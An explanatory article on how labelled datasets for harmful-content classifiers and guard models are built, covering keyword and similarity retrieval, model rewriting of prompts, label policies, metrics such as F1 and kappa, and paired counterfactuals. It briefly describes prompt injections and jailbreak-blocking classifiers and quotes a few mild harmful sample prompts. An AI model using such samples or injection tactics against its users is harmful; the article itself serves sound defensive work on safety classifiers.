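# How labelled datasets for harmful-content classifiers are built: expanding the corpus, rewriting harmful text into implicit form, and calibrating labels

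## What does a labelled dataset for a harmful-content classifier contain?

A harmful-content classifier is a model that reads a text and decides whether it breaks a content policy, the written rules that define what counts as harmful. The text can be a forum post, a user's prompt to a chatbot, or the chatbot's response. Developers usually call the classifier a guard model when it sits between a language model and its users, because it can block a prompt before the language model answers or block a response before the user sees it. The classifier learns how to decide from a labelled dataset, a large collection of texts that people or other models have marked as harmful or harmless.

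Early datasets contained online comments labelled by crowd workers. Civil Comments, an archive of comments from news sites, keeps each rater's vote, and most comments have four raters. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) counts one of these comments as toxic when at least half of its raters call it toxic or very toxic. Under this rule, 7.6% of 1.25 million comments are toxic.

The best-known classifier of that period is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 after a collaboration with Wikimedia. It is free to use and gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to label their data, filter training text for language models, and evaluate the finished models. Jigsaw will end the service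 on December 31, 2026. It stopped taking access requests in February and offers no help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Much of the work has moved from comments to conversations with language models. ToxicChat and BeaverTails, both from 2023, and WildGuard, from 2024, label what people ask chatbots, what chatbots answer, or both. CHILLGuard, a Chinese guard model from June 2026, belongs to this group and combines most of the current methods for building a dataset. In *CHILLGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) expanded a corpus by retrieval, had a model rewrite harmful prompts to make the harm implicit, and corrected the labels by a vote among several models. The resulting dataset has 405,007 training examples and 51,745 test examples.

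### One row

Each row contains at least a text and a binary label, safe or unsafe. Most newer datasets add a category from a taxonomy, which is a policy's list of types of harm. For example, a row in CHILLGuard's format might contain the prompt "Write a notice saying we don't rent to people from that province", the label "unsafe", the category "regional discrimination" and a note that the prompt came from a rewriting step.

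Some datasets also grade severity. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model that rates texts as safe, controversial or unsafe, where "controversial" covers texts on which reasonable policies differ. For responses, the model also reports whether the chatbot refused the request.

The source field records which labeller produced each label and when. Without it, a user who sees that labels have changed can't tell whether the data changed or the labeller did. Jigsaw, for example, retrained its Perspective scoring service over the years without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of prompts with Perspective scores, a later version of the service moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way. Hartmann and colleagues put the net fall in toxic prompts at 49%.

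### Prompt, response or pair

A dataset's builders also have to decide whether a label applies to the prompt, the response or the two together. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "How can I get into my neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password?" The prompt asks for something harmful, but the interaction is safe if the chatbot declines and offers help with the user's own router. It is harmful if the chatbot starts to list the steps. An innocent prompt can also lead to a harmful interaction, as when someone asks about a cough medicine and gets a dangerous dose in reply. A labeller can't sensibly label a response such as "Yes, twice a day is fine" without seeing the question.

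Mishra and colleagues measured how often a prompt's label matches the label for the whole interaction, meaning the prompt and its response together. They took 6,000 prompts from four public datasets, kept the original labels, and had seven open-weight models answer every prompt. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent. Dropping a few unclear cases left 41,944 prompt-response pairs. The source datasets had labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 1,535 pairs (3.66%) were judged harmful. The two labels matched on 50.46% of pairs. The outcome depended heavily on the model. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, 159 did so from exactly one and only 18 from all seven.

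The 50% figure needs some care. "Malicious" had different meanings in the source datasets. In one of them, AdvBench, it means a harmful instruction, and AdvBench supplied 520 of the 3,178 malicious prompts. The other 2,658 came from two datasets in which it means a prompt injection, a text that tries to override the instructions a model has already received. An injection can ask for something quite harmless, so a safe response to it does not show that the model resisted any harm. Part of the mismatch therefore comes from comparing answers to different questions. The judge is probably not to blame, since two human annotators who checked 1,050 pairs agreed with the prompt labels only 57% and 61% of the time. The differences among the seven models also survive this objection, because every model saw the same prompts. (None of the seven was a frontier model, so the 3.66% should not be read as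 a general rate.)

In at least one case, reusing labels from one unit for another made a classifier only slightly less accurate. BeaverTails labels responses, and *HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier on both the prompts and the responses using those labels. It measured AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one. For illegal acts, AUC was 0.834 on responses and 0.798 on prompts. For sexual content, it was slightly higher on prompts, at 0.960 against 0.951. On average, AUC was 0.015 lower on prompts. The drop was largest where the harm lay in the response, for example when a vague question about money drew specific advice on fraud.

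### Training, testing and the usual measures

Builders normally divide the rows into three parts. They train the classifier on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings, such as the score above which a text counts as harmful, and measure the result on the test set, which plays no part in the earlier steps. Mishra and colleagues used 29,710 pairs for training, 5,236 for validation and 6,998 for testing. They also kept every prompt in the test set out of the training data, because each prompt appears in seven pairs and a classifier trained on some of them could do well on the rest by memorization.

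Suppose a test set holds 1,000 texts, and the gold labels (those the scorer treats as correct) mark 100 of them as harmful. A classifier flags 120 texts, of which 80 are harmful and 40 are harmless. It therefore misses 20 harmful texts and correctly passes 860 harmless ones.

| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged texts that are harmful | 80 / 120 = 0.67 |
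| Recall | Share of harmful texts that the classifier flags | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73 |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless texts that the classifier flags | 40 / 900 = 0.044 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement between two labellers beyond chance | (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.69 |

Kappa measures how much two labellers agree beyond what chance would give. The classifier and gold labels agree on 940 of the 1,000 texts, or 0.94. If one labeller flagged 12% of texts at random and another flagged 10% at random, both would say "harmful" on 0.12 × 0.10 = 0.012 of the texts and "harmless" on 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.792, for a total chance agreement of 0.804. Kappa is the agreement above chance, 0.94 − 0.804, divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, 1 − 0.804. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level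 agreement.

The same correction applies to the 50.46% agreement between prompt labels and interaction labels. Because 53% of prompts are malicious and 3.66% of pairs are harmful, the two labels would agree about 47% of the time by chance. Kappa is 0.06, so the prompt label is almost no help in predicting the interaction label in that corpus.

Accuracy is a poor guide when harmful texts are rare. A classifier that never flags anything would score 90% in the example above. Yu and colleagues give this as their reason for reporting F1 with "unsafe" as the class to be found. One weakness of F1 is that it changes with the share of harmful texts, even when the classifier stays the same. With the same recall of 0.80 and false-positive rate of 0.044, a classifier tested on 1,000 texts, half of them harmful, catches 400 and raises 22 false alarms, for a precision of 0.95. If only 10 of the 1,000 texts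 are harmful, it catches 8 and raises 44 false alarms, and precision falls to 0.15.

Mishra and colleagues ran the WildGuard classifier on their test pairs but showed it only the prompts. Recall was 0.84 and precision 0.06, which implies that it flagged nearly half of the harmless interactions. WildGuard was trained to recognise harmful prompts, and many of the test prompts were harmful. It lost most of its precision because the gold labels described the interactions rather than the prompts alone.

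### A label presupposes a policy

A post that explains how to cheat in a video game may break a gaming forum's rules but be acceptable elsewhere. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* uses the gaming forum as an example of a site that might want its own rule. The classifier it announces receives the policy as an input each time someone uses it, whereas a conventional classifier learns whatever policy the labellers had in mind from their labels.

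So two datasets can disagree without either containing errors. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports an audit of benchmark items whose original labels contradicted a different policy based on rules from OpenAI and from MLCommons, an industry consortium. It changed labels for its own evaluation but attributes many of the changes to different policy assumptions or to borderline cases, such as security advice that describes an attack in order to prevent it. *Case as Judge* (2026) deliberately includes 10,000 posts, out of 50,000, whose labels change when the policy does.

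The Qwen Team's guard model can run in a strict mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, or a loose mode, which counts them as safe. On the prompts of ToxicChat, the largest version had an F1 of 68.9 (out of 100) in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another English dataset, the same version had an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The builders of Aegis probably set a much lower threshold for labelling a text unsafe than the builders of ToxicChat did.

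Labels can depart from their makers' published policy. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to annotators require only one of these conditions. A rude remark that would not make anyone leave is therefore labelled toxic in the training data, even though it does not meet the published definition.

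CHILLGuard's taxonomy, with five broad categories and 31 narrow ones, shows how much a policy can reflect one country's law. Yu and colleagues present it as a new taxonomy grounded in three Chinese legal texts, including the interim rules on generative AI services. The 31 categories also match, item for item, the list of risks in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. Under that standard, a provider's rules for safety annotation should cover all 31 risks, so the taxonomy is of practical use to companies in China. Qwen3Guard also comes from a Chinese company, Alibaba, but its nine categories are quite different.

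| Subject | CHILLGuard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Inciting subversion or separatism; harming national security or the national image | Deliberate falsehoods about governments, history or public figures |
| Discrimination | Nine categories, among them region, age, occupation and health | Part of "unethical acts" |
| Suicide and self-harm | No category of its own | One category |
| Commerce | Five categories, among them trade secrets and unfair competition | Copyright only |
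| Attempts to override a model's instructions | No category of its own | One category, for prompts only |
| Wrong or useless answers | Two categories | None |

The political row matters most for labelling. A true statement that damages the national image can be unsafe under CHILLGuard's wording, but Qwen3Guard's definition covers only demonstrably untrue statements. However well a classifier learns one of these rules, it will be marked wrong on some examples in a test set labelled under the other.

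The last row is also odd, because it applies a rule about answers to prompts. The national standard lists inaccurate and unhelpful content as risks of training data and generated content, for services with high safety needs such as medical or financial information. CHILLGuard's own examples are prompts, which cannot be unhelpful to the user who writes them. Presumably the label means that the prompt asks for or contains such material. Qwen3Guard has no comparable category, and its smallest version reached an F1 of about 45 on these items in strict mode, against 74 on CHILLGuard's whole test set. Li and colleagues similarly attribute the failure of ShieldGemma, a Google guard model, on one benchmark to gaps in its published taxonomy, which leaves out copyright, phishing and manipulation, the subjects of many of the benchmark's requests.

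No taxonomy of harms has become standard. The MLCommons list of hazards comes closest, but *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, notes that many organisations still use their own definitions. Anyone who merges datasets therefore has to translate between schemes. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined nine datasets and reduced their categories to 19 and then to 15, partly by joining hate speech with discrimination. That is reasonable for many purposes, but it would erase the nine distinctions that CHILLGuard draws under discrimination. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) counts at least ten schemes that do not correspond to one another and treats every mapping between them as a judgment. It keeps the exact original label beside the translated one, so a reader who disagrees can redo the mapping. This seems easy enough that everyone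 who merges datasets should do it.

### Explicit and implicit harm

Texts in the same category, such as regional discrimination, can differ greatly in how openly they express the harm. "People from that town are thieves, so don't hire them" is explicit because it states the insult directly. "Our new colleague is from that town. I've bought a lock for my drawer" is implicit because it contains no hostile word, and the reader has to supply the prejudice that connects its two sentences.

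Implicit texts are much harder to classify. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, which relies on background knowledge that an isolated sentence does not provide. Yu and colleagues argue that most existing datasets make this worse because they consist mainly of explicit requests, which people writing in Chinese can avoid in many ways, including euphemisms and characters that sound like a banned word. Implicit texts are also harder to label. The remark about the drawer may be innocent if the writer's old lock broke last week, but a labeller who sees only the row's two sentences cannot check that.

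## How is a corpus of harmful text gathered and expanded by retrieval?

Harmful text is rare in most sources. If one post in 200 is harmful, labelling 10,000 random posts yields about 50 harmful examples. That is too few to train a classifier on one category, let alone on CHILLGuard's 31.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) took random sampling about as far as anyone has. It drew 240,000 tweets from everything posted on Twitter on September 21, 2022, with 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English. Three annotators read every tweet. On average 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, so 720,000 readings produced roughly 1,700 examples. The Kenyan sample contained 31 hateful tweets out of 20,000. Random samples are useful for measuring how common hate is and for testing classifiers, but they are too expensive to be a practical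 source of training data.

Builders search for harmful text with keyword lists, models that filter large collections, or comparisons with examples they already have. Each method saves labour by narrowing the search to where builders expect harm, so each can miss harm they don't expect.

### Keyword lists

The simplest search collects every post that contains a word from a list. *Hate Lingo* (2018) used expressions from Hatebase, an online catalogue of hateful terms that closed in 2022. To find abuse aimed at a particular person, the paper kept only tweets that contained one of these expressions, mentioned another account and used a word such as "you". This produced 28,318 tweets, and annotators labelled 97.8% of a sample as hate speech.

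Most keyword lists are less precise. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) compares four Twitter datasets built by keyword search and reports that the share of hateful tweets ranged from 6% to 31%. Many listed words have innocent uses. For example, one harmless tweet contains "white trash" in a joke about a musician's name.

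Labellers can discard harmless matches, but they never see harmful posts that match no word on the list. A list of slurs would miss the remark about the new colleague and the drawer lock, for example.

### Filtering a large collection with a model

A language model can read for meaning, so it can search for pages by subject rather than by keyword. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, started with 1 million random pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni a prompt that described five kinds of harm and asked it to pick out any page with even a remote connection to one of them. It picked about 50,000. The researchers chose pages from these that covered every kind of harm, added some unrelated ones, and had two experts label the resulting 491 pages.

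A filter like this needs high recall more than high precision, because people can discard a harmless page at the next stage, but a harmful page that the filter rejects is lost. Mendu and colleagues report 100% recall on about 200 pages, but they found those pages by typing queries about each harm into search engines. Pages that rank high for such queries probably make their subject obvious, so the result is weak evidence that the filter catches harmful pages whose subject is less obvious.

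Their later figures also suggest that the first filter missed some pages. Using a more careful prompt, they estimated that 2.1% to 4.1% of pages in large web collections are harmful and that another 3.4% to 10.6% discuss harmful subjects neutrally. The first filter should have kept both kinds, which even at the lowest estimates would be 55,000 pages per million. The shortfall is small, and the later prompt may flag too many pages, so this is only weak evidence.

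A better check is to label a random sample of the rejected pages. If 2 out of 1,000 turn out to be harmful, the filter missed about 1,900 harmful pages among the 950,000 it rejected, and the builder can decide whether that matters.

### Similarity search

Similarity search takes less compute than running a large model over every text. An embedding model goes through the collection once and turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The builder then embeds a query and retrieves the texts whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

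The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

A toy embedding might have two numbers, the first measuring how much a text concerns renting and the second how much it concerns regional origin. The query "regional discrimination, landlord, province" might then have the embedding (3, 4), whose length is 5.

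| Text | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| "No tenants from that province" | (4, 3) | (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| "Landlords may not turn away tenants because they come from that province" | (8, 6) | (24 + 24) / (5 × 10) = 0.96 |
| "The noodles in that province are superb" | (0, 5) | (0 + 20) / (5 × 5) = 0.80 |
| "How do I bleed the radiator in a rented flat?" | (5, 0) | (15 + 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.60 |

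Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, none with such a tidy meaning, but the top two rows show a real limitation. One text is a refusal to rent to people because of their origin and the other is a rule against doing so, yet their similarity scores are the same. Similarity depends mostly on a text's topic and much less on its stance, so retrieved texts still need labels. This also makes retrieval a useful source of hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

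### How CHILLGuard searches

CHILLGuard's builders combined a keyword search with a similarity search. Yu and colleagues worked as follows:

1. They wrote 20 seed keywords for each of the 31 categories, 620 in all.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, expanded these to about 80 per category, or 2,480 in total.
3. They searched Quora, X and Weibo for each keyword, both in Chinese and in English translation, and collected about 480,000 texts. That is nearly 200 per keyword.
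4. A multilingual embedding model, bge-m3, embedded every text, and the builders stored the results in a database.
5. They made each query from the name of the broad category, the name of the narrow category and a few random keywords from that category's list.
6. For each query they retrieved the 100 nearest texts and picked five of them at random.
7. A language model edited these texts into prompts that a user might type, with instructions to change as little as possible and add no new information. The builders chose an "uncensored" model, Dolphin-Mistral, because ordinary models often refuse to write harmful prompts.

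The last step might turn a Weibo post such as "Landlords here are right to refuse people from that province" into the question "Why are landlords right to refuse people from that province?" The whole stage produced 59,520 prompts, or 1,920 per category if the builders divided them equally.

The random choice in step 6 adds variety. A query's five nearest texts are always the same, and on social media several may be near copies of one popular post. When the builders draw five texts at random from 100, two runs of the same query have only 0.25 texts in common on average (5 × 5 / 100). The random keywords in step 5 vary the results further.

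The chosen texts are less relevant, since their average rank is about 50 instead of 3. With some 15,000 texts per category, the fiftieth-nearest text will usually still be on topic, but it may not be for a category that people rarely write about, such as the infringement of someone's "honor rights".

The similarity search runs after the keyword search and covers only the texts already collected. It can find a harmful text that lacks the words in a particular query, but that text will normally have entered the corpus through another word on the list. Gemini's expansion makes the list four times longer, but only with words that the model associates with the existing ones. A euphemism that has only recently become popular is likely to be missing unless one of the builders knew it.

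### What went into the training set

Retrieval supplied only about a tenth of the finished training set.

| Source | Examples | Share of the training set | Labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, Chinese part | 213,315 | 52.7% | 84.0% |
| OpenGuardrails, Chinese part | 70,908 | 17.5% | 43.5% |
| Rewritten prompts | 77,351 | 19.1% | 55.9% |
| Retrieval | 40,920 | 10.1% | 43.2% |
| Unaltered real prompts | 2,513 | 0.6% | 86.4% |
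| Total | 405,007 | 100% | 67.4% |

About 70% of the examples come from the existing public collections PolyGuard and OpenGuardrails, rather than from CHILLGuard's own search or rewriting. The real prompts came from live chatbot services, and Yu and colleagues used most of them as source material for rewriting.

Retrieval supplied 23,250 of the 131,891 unsafe examples, or 18%, and the two public collections supplied 56%. Only 343 of the unsafe examples are unaltered prompts typed by real users.

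The 43% share of safe prompts among the retrieval prompts probably reflects a quota rather than how often a search for harm turns up harmless text. The safe and unsafe counts are both exact multiples of 31, which suggests a quota of 570 safe and 750 unsafe prompts per category. The total of 59,520 equals the number of retrieval prompts in the finished training and test sets together, so it must be a count after duplicates and unusable text were removed. Yu and colleagues do not report how many prompts they discarded.

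### Finding only what the seeds describe

The main objection to keyword and similarity search is that they return more of what the builder already had in mind. A classifier trained on the results may learn to detect the builder's search terms instead of the harm.

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found a case of this in what was then the most popular dataset of abusive tweets. Waseem and Hovy had built the dataset by searching for 17 words and phrases that often accompany abuse. Many of the tweets they collected were about women in sport, particularly whether women should commentate on football. As a result, "commentator", "football" and "sport" were among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse in the dataset. In a Twitter dataset closer to a random sample, nearly all of the top ten were swear words and slurs.

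Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the football-heavy dataset and ran it on 500 random tweets that contained "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them as abusive. The researchers read the tweets and judged at most 5% abusive, so more than 90% of the flags were wrong.

Ordinary testing had not revealed the problem, because the test tweets came from the same search as the training tweets. On its own data the classifier had an F1 of 80.5 (averaged over the abusive and harmless classes), which fell to 74.7 when 25 topic words were removed. On tweets from the less biased dataset it scored 60.9, while a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments scored 85.8. The abusive tweets also came mostly from three accounts. One had written 99% of the racist tweets and the other two more than 70% of the sexist ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising their writing style.

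Keyword searches can also find implicit harm, depending on the keywords. Lists of slurs find only explicit harm, but Waseem and Hovy had mostly searched for topics. Wiegand and colleagues measured the share of abusive posts that contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words. It was 33% to 51% in three datasets built around topics, and 65% to 77% in three built from boosted random samples (random posts plus extra ones from likely sources of abuse, such as blocked users). Topic searches therefore brought in more implicit abuse, but a classifier trained on the results might learn the topic instead of the abuse. In *Implicitly abusive language* (2021), Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder later argued that existing datasets make implicit abuse hard to learn and that researchers should divide it into subtypes and work on them separately.

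The six datasets also came from different websites, which might explain some of the differences between them. To rule this out, Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, drew both kinds of sample from the same collection, and did so for two collections. They report these F1 scores for the abusive class:

| Collection | Boosted random sample | Topic sample |
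|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia discussions | 65.6 | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments (news sites) | 33.7 | 28.9 |

Topic sampling lowered the score by 14 points in one collection and by 5 in the other, while the choice of collection made a difference of 23 to 32 points. Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method. They put the effect of sampling at about one point, but this matches only their scores for the harmless class. Their experiment doesn't address the football problem, because they trained and tested each classifier on the same kind of sample. In Wiegand and colleagues' study, the problem appeared when the classifier was tested on tweets from outside the search used to collect its training data.

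As a remedy, Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding random posts that contain the suspect words, since most of these posts will be harmless. CHILLGuard's safe retrieval prompts should have a similar effect. They come from the same keyword searches as the unsafe ones, so a classifier can't rely on a keyword as proof of harm. This is a good reason to keep the harmless results of a search, though it doesn't help with harms that no keyword describes.

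### Performance on an ordinary day

*HateDay* gives some idea of how much such gaps matter in practice. Tonneau and colleagues tested public hate-speech classifiers, two general language models and Perspective API on their random tweets. Average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a collection of short test cases.

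Average precision, like F1, drops when hate is rarer even if the classifier stays the same, so biased searches don't explain all of that fall. Random scores would give an average precision of about 0.7% here, so 9.4% is well above chance.

The evidence on targets is more relevant to the objection. Tonneau and colleagues compared the groups that academic datasets focus on with the groups that people attacked on the day sampled. Political hate reached 66% of all hate in the German sample, and in two-thirds of the 12 samples it was much more common than in the datasets. Religious hate was less common than in the datasets. The classifiers did better where the two distributions were more similar (correlation 0.76). Their performance did not correlate significantly with the amount of labelled data.

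This supports the view that builders should worry more about which kinds of harm they collect than about how many examples they have. The support is only moderate because there are 12 samples and India complicates the comparison. India had a fairly close match and the highest score, 42.9%, but it also had the highest share of hateful tweets, 1.7%, which by itself raises average precision. The classifiers date from August 2024 or earlier, and the two language models had only 8 billion parameters. Current models would probably score higher, but the mismatch in targets is a property of the datasets and would remain.

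### Pooling and active learning

Rahman and colleagues tried to widen the search without the cost of labelling a random sample. They borrowed a method called pooling from research on search engines, where there is a similar problem because only a few documents in a huge collection are relevant to a query and nobody can read them all. Judges read the documents that several different search systems rank highly, expecting one system to find relevant documents that another misses.

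For hate speech, Rahman and colleagues trained five types of classifier on each of five older datasets. They ran the classifiers over a large random collection of tweets and pooled every tweet that any classifier scored above a threshold. They then labelled a random sample of the pool rather than the highest-scoring tweets, which turned out to be too similar to one another.

Of the 4,725 tweets in the final analysis, 14.1% were hateful, about 20 times the average rate in *HateDay*. The researchers measured breadth as the number of hateful tweets without a known hate word for every 100 with one. This number was 14.6 for the pool and 10.4 for an earlier dataset that combined keyword search with random sampling. It is zero by definition for datasets built only by searching for known hate words.

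Pooling can find tweets without hate words because a classifier learns from all the words in its training posts, including those that tend to appear near a slur. But most of the older datasets came from keyword searches, so the pool still leans towards familiar kinds of hate. The advantage in breadth is also modest and rests on about 85 tweets, and the annotators often disagreed about what was hateful (a kappa for more than two annotators was only 0.16).

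The best of three models that Rahman and colleagues trained on their dataset did worse on hateful tweets without hate words, with an F1 of 27 compared with 48 on those with hate words. The score of 27 is based on just 15 hateful tweets, of which the model found four, so the true gap could be much larger or smaller.

Active learning reduces the dependence on older datasets. The builder labels a few examples, trains a classifier on them, uses the classifier to choose the next text to label, and retrains it with the new label. Two rules for choosing are common. Suppose three unlabelled posts have estimated probabilities of being hateful of 0.97, 0.52 and 0.04. One rule selects the post at 0.52, where the classifier is least certain. The other selects the post at 0.97, which is most likely to be hateful. When harmful text is rare, the second rule finds more of it, and the classifier is wrong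 often enough that many harmless posts get labelled too.

Rahman and colleagues tested both rules by replaying the process on their pooled tweets, starting with five hateful and five harmless ones. Picking the tweets most likely to be hateful worked better. It found about 80% of the hateful tweets after labelling half of the pool, whereas random picking would find about 50%. Because the pool was already rich in hate, we can't tell from this result how well ten seeds would do in a raw collection where one post in 200 is harmful. Rahman and colleagues expect better results there because the classifier would have more posts to choose from. That seems plausible for the amount of hate found, but variety is a greater concern because a classifier that always picks the post most likely to be hateful may keep returning to the kinds of hate in its first few examples. Labelling some random posts as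 well would be an easy safeguard.

### Does retrieved text improve generated examples?

Builders can also skip the search and have a model write examples from a policy alone, so gathering a corpus is worth the effort only if basing the examples on retrieved text makes them better.

In *SynthesizRR*, Divekar and Durrett (2024) ran a fairly direct comparison of generating training examples with and without retrieved documents. They used six classification tasks, including news topics, humour and political bias, and had Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 write examples for each label. In one condition the model received only an instruction and the label. In the other it also received a retrieved document to use as raw material, a different one for each example. The researchers then trained a smaller classifier on the output and measured its accuracy on existing test data.

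| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Generated without retrieval, no examples in the prompt | 65.3% |
| Generated with retrieval, no examples in the prompt | 77.3% |
| Generated without retrieval, 32 examples in the prompt | 80.1% |
| Generated with retrieval, 3 examples in the prompt | 81.4% |
| The seed examples alone | 80.3% |
| The full original training set | 89.4% |

Retrieval added 12 points when the prompt contained no examples. This comparison slightly favors retrieval, because it used the seed examples as search queries, while the other condition had no access to them. When both prompts contained examples, the gain shrank to 1.3 points.

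Training directly on the seeds, of which there were only 50 to 100 per label, worked about as well as training on thousands of generated examples. Retrieval improved on the seeds by about one point.

Retrieval had a much clearer effect on variety. Among 8,000 generated product reviews, those written without retrieval mentioned 480 different organisations and those written with it mentioned 2,718. The same number of real reviews mentioned 3,943. Retrieval could also add variety to a harmful-content dataset, since a model generating text without it may repeat the same few groups, places and insults.

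None of the six tasks involved harmful content. The closest was detecting political bias in news articles. Retrieval lowered accuracy on that task from 72.6% to 69.8% when the prompt contained no examples, and raised it from 74.5% to 78.5% when it did. The test set had 65 articles, so each change amounts to two or three articles.

In *CRAFT Your Dataset*, Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched 383 million documents for those most similar to a handful of seeds, then used a model to turn the results into question-answer pairs, summaries or recipes. With eight seeds and 25,000 generated examples, their method beat Self-Instruct, in which a model invents new examples from the seeds, on every task but one. It beat Evol-Instruct, in which a model rewrites the seeds into harder versions, on all of them. Its scores also varied less with who or what had written the seeds, with an average standard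 deviation of 1.6 points across three sources, compared with 4.3 for Self-Instruct and 3.5 for Evol-Instruct.

More data generally helped, except for recipes. Performance on recipes fell as the dataset grew from 32 to 25,000 examples, apparently because the search had run out of relevant pages and was returning worse ones. Rare categories of harm could easily have the same problem. CHILLGuard retrieved no more than the 100 nearest texts for a query, but if the corpus contains only 30 relevant texts, the other 70 will be off topic.

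These experiments are only indirect evidence about CHILLGuard, because they differ from it in method as well as subject. Divekar and Durrett's model wrote a new text to fit a label chosen in advance, whereas CHILLGuard's model lightly edited an existing text, which a panel of models then labelled. Light editing should preserve more of how people really write, but it leaves the builder more dependent on what the search finds.

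Yu and colleagues report what happens when they leave out the rewritten prompts or change the training procedure, but not when they leave out only the retrieved ones. A useful test would replace the 40,920 retrieved prompts with an equal number written from the category definitions and retrain the classifier. CHILLGuard's full test set would favour retrieval in this comparison, because 36% of it came from the same search. The 1,184 unaltered real prompts in the test set would be fairer, although only 254 of them are unsafe, or about eight per category.

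## How are harmful and harmless examples generated from a written policy?

A builder with a written policy can also have a language model write the examples. This makes rare harms as easy to cover as common ones, because the builder can request 500 prompts about each. Each prompt also comes with a provisional label, since the model wrote it to be either harmful or harmless.

Anthropic used this method for its Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues described in 2025. The classifiers were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. A narrow "constitution", centred on chemistry, set out in plain language what people may and may not ask for. Models wrote training examples for the allowed and forbidden categories, and Anthropic trained one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The 2026 successor, Constitutional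 Classifiers++, judges each response together with the conversation that led to it, so it has to learn from whole exchanges.

Anthropic has not released these classifiers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware, describes its classifier as the first of this kind that anyone can download. HaloGuard classifies only prompts, but it extends the method to 46 policies and about 1.26 million records. Most of its design is meant to stop the classifier from learning keywords.

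### Hard negatives and paired counterfactuals

A classifier learns whatever most easily separates the two labels in its training data. Suppose a model writes 100 harmful prompts about landlords who turn people away because of their origin, and 100 harmless prompts about anything. The word "landlord" might appear in 90 of the harmful prompts and 2 of the harmless ones, so 98% of the prompts containing it (90 / 92) would be harmful. The classifier can do well on this data by flagging "landlord", but it will then also block a tenant who asks how to complain about their landlord.

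Hard negatives remove this shortcut. If the builder adds 88 harmless prompts about landlords, the word appears 90 times in each class and no longer helps predict the label. CHILLGuard gets its hard negatives from keyword searches. A model working from a policy can produce a closer match called a paired counterfactual, which is a harmless version of one particular harmful example, with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent.

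*HaloGuard 1.0* traces the idea to two papers from 2020 on general language tasks. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton revised documents so that the correct label flipped while most of the wording stayed. In a film review, for instance, "slow, and I loved it" could become "slow, and I hated it". Classifiers trained on either the original or the revised documents failed on the other set, which suggests that twins work best as an addition to ordinary examples. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues made similar small changes to test items to see whether a model's answer changes when it should.

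A mild pair for a content policy might be:

- Harmful: "Write a letter turning down a tenant because she comes from that province."
- Harmless: "Write a letter for a tenant turned down because she comes from that province."

Twelve of the first prompt's thirteen words also appear in the second, so a classifier has to distinguish the two prompts by whom the letter would help.

The Qwen Team also generated pairs for Qwen3Guard, but the two prompts in its example, "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", share only their sentence form.

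| | Landlord pair | Bomb and cake |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Topic and nearly every word | "How to make a ..." |
| Changes | Whom the text helps | Topic |
| Shortcut it removes | Flagging "tenant" or "province" | Flagging "make" |
| Shortcut it leaves | Any phrasing typical of harmless twins | Flagging "bomb" |

The bomb and cake pair helps a classifier avoid one mistake, but it won't keep the classifier from flagging a curator who asks how museums make an old bomb safe to display. If a dataset had many such pairs and no closer ones, the word "bomb" would become an even better predictor of harm.

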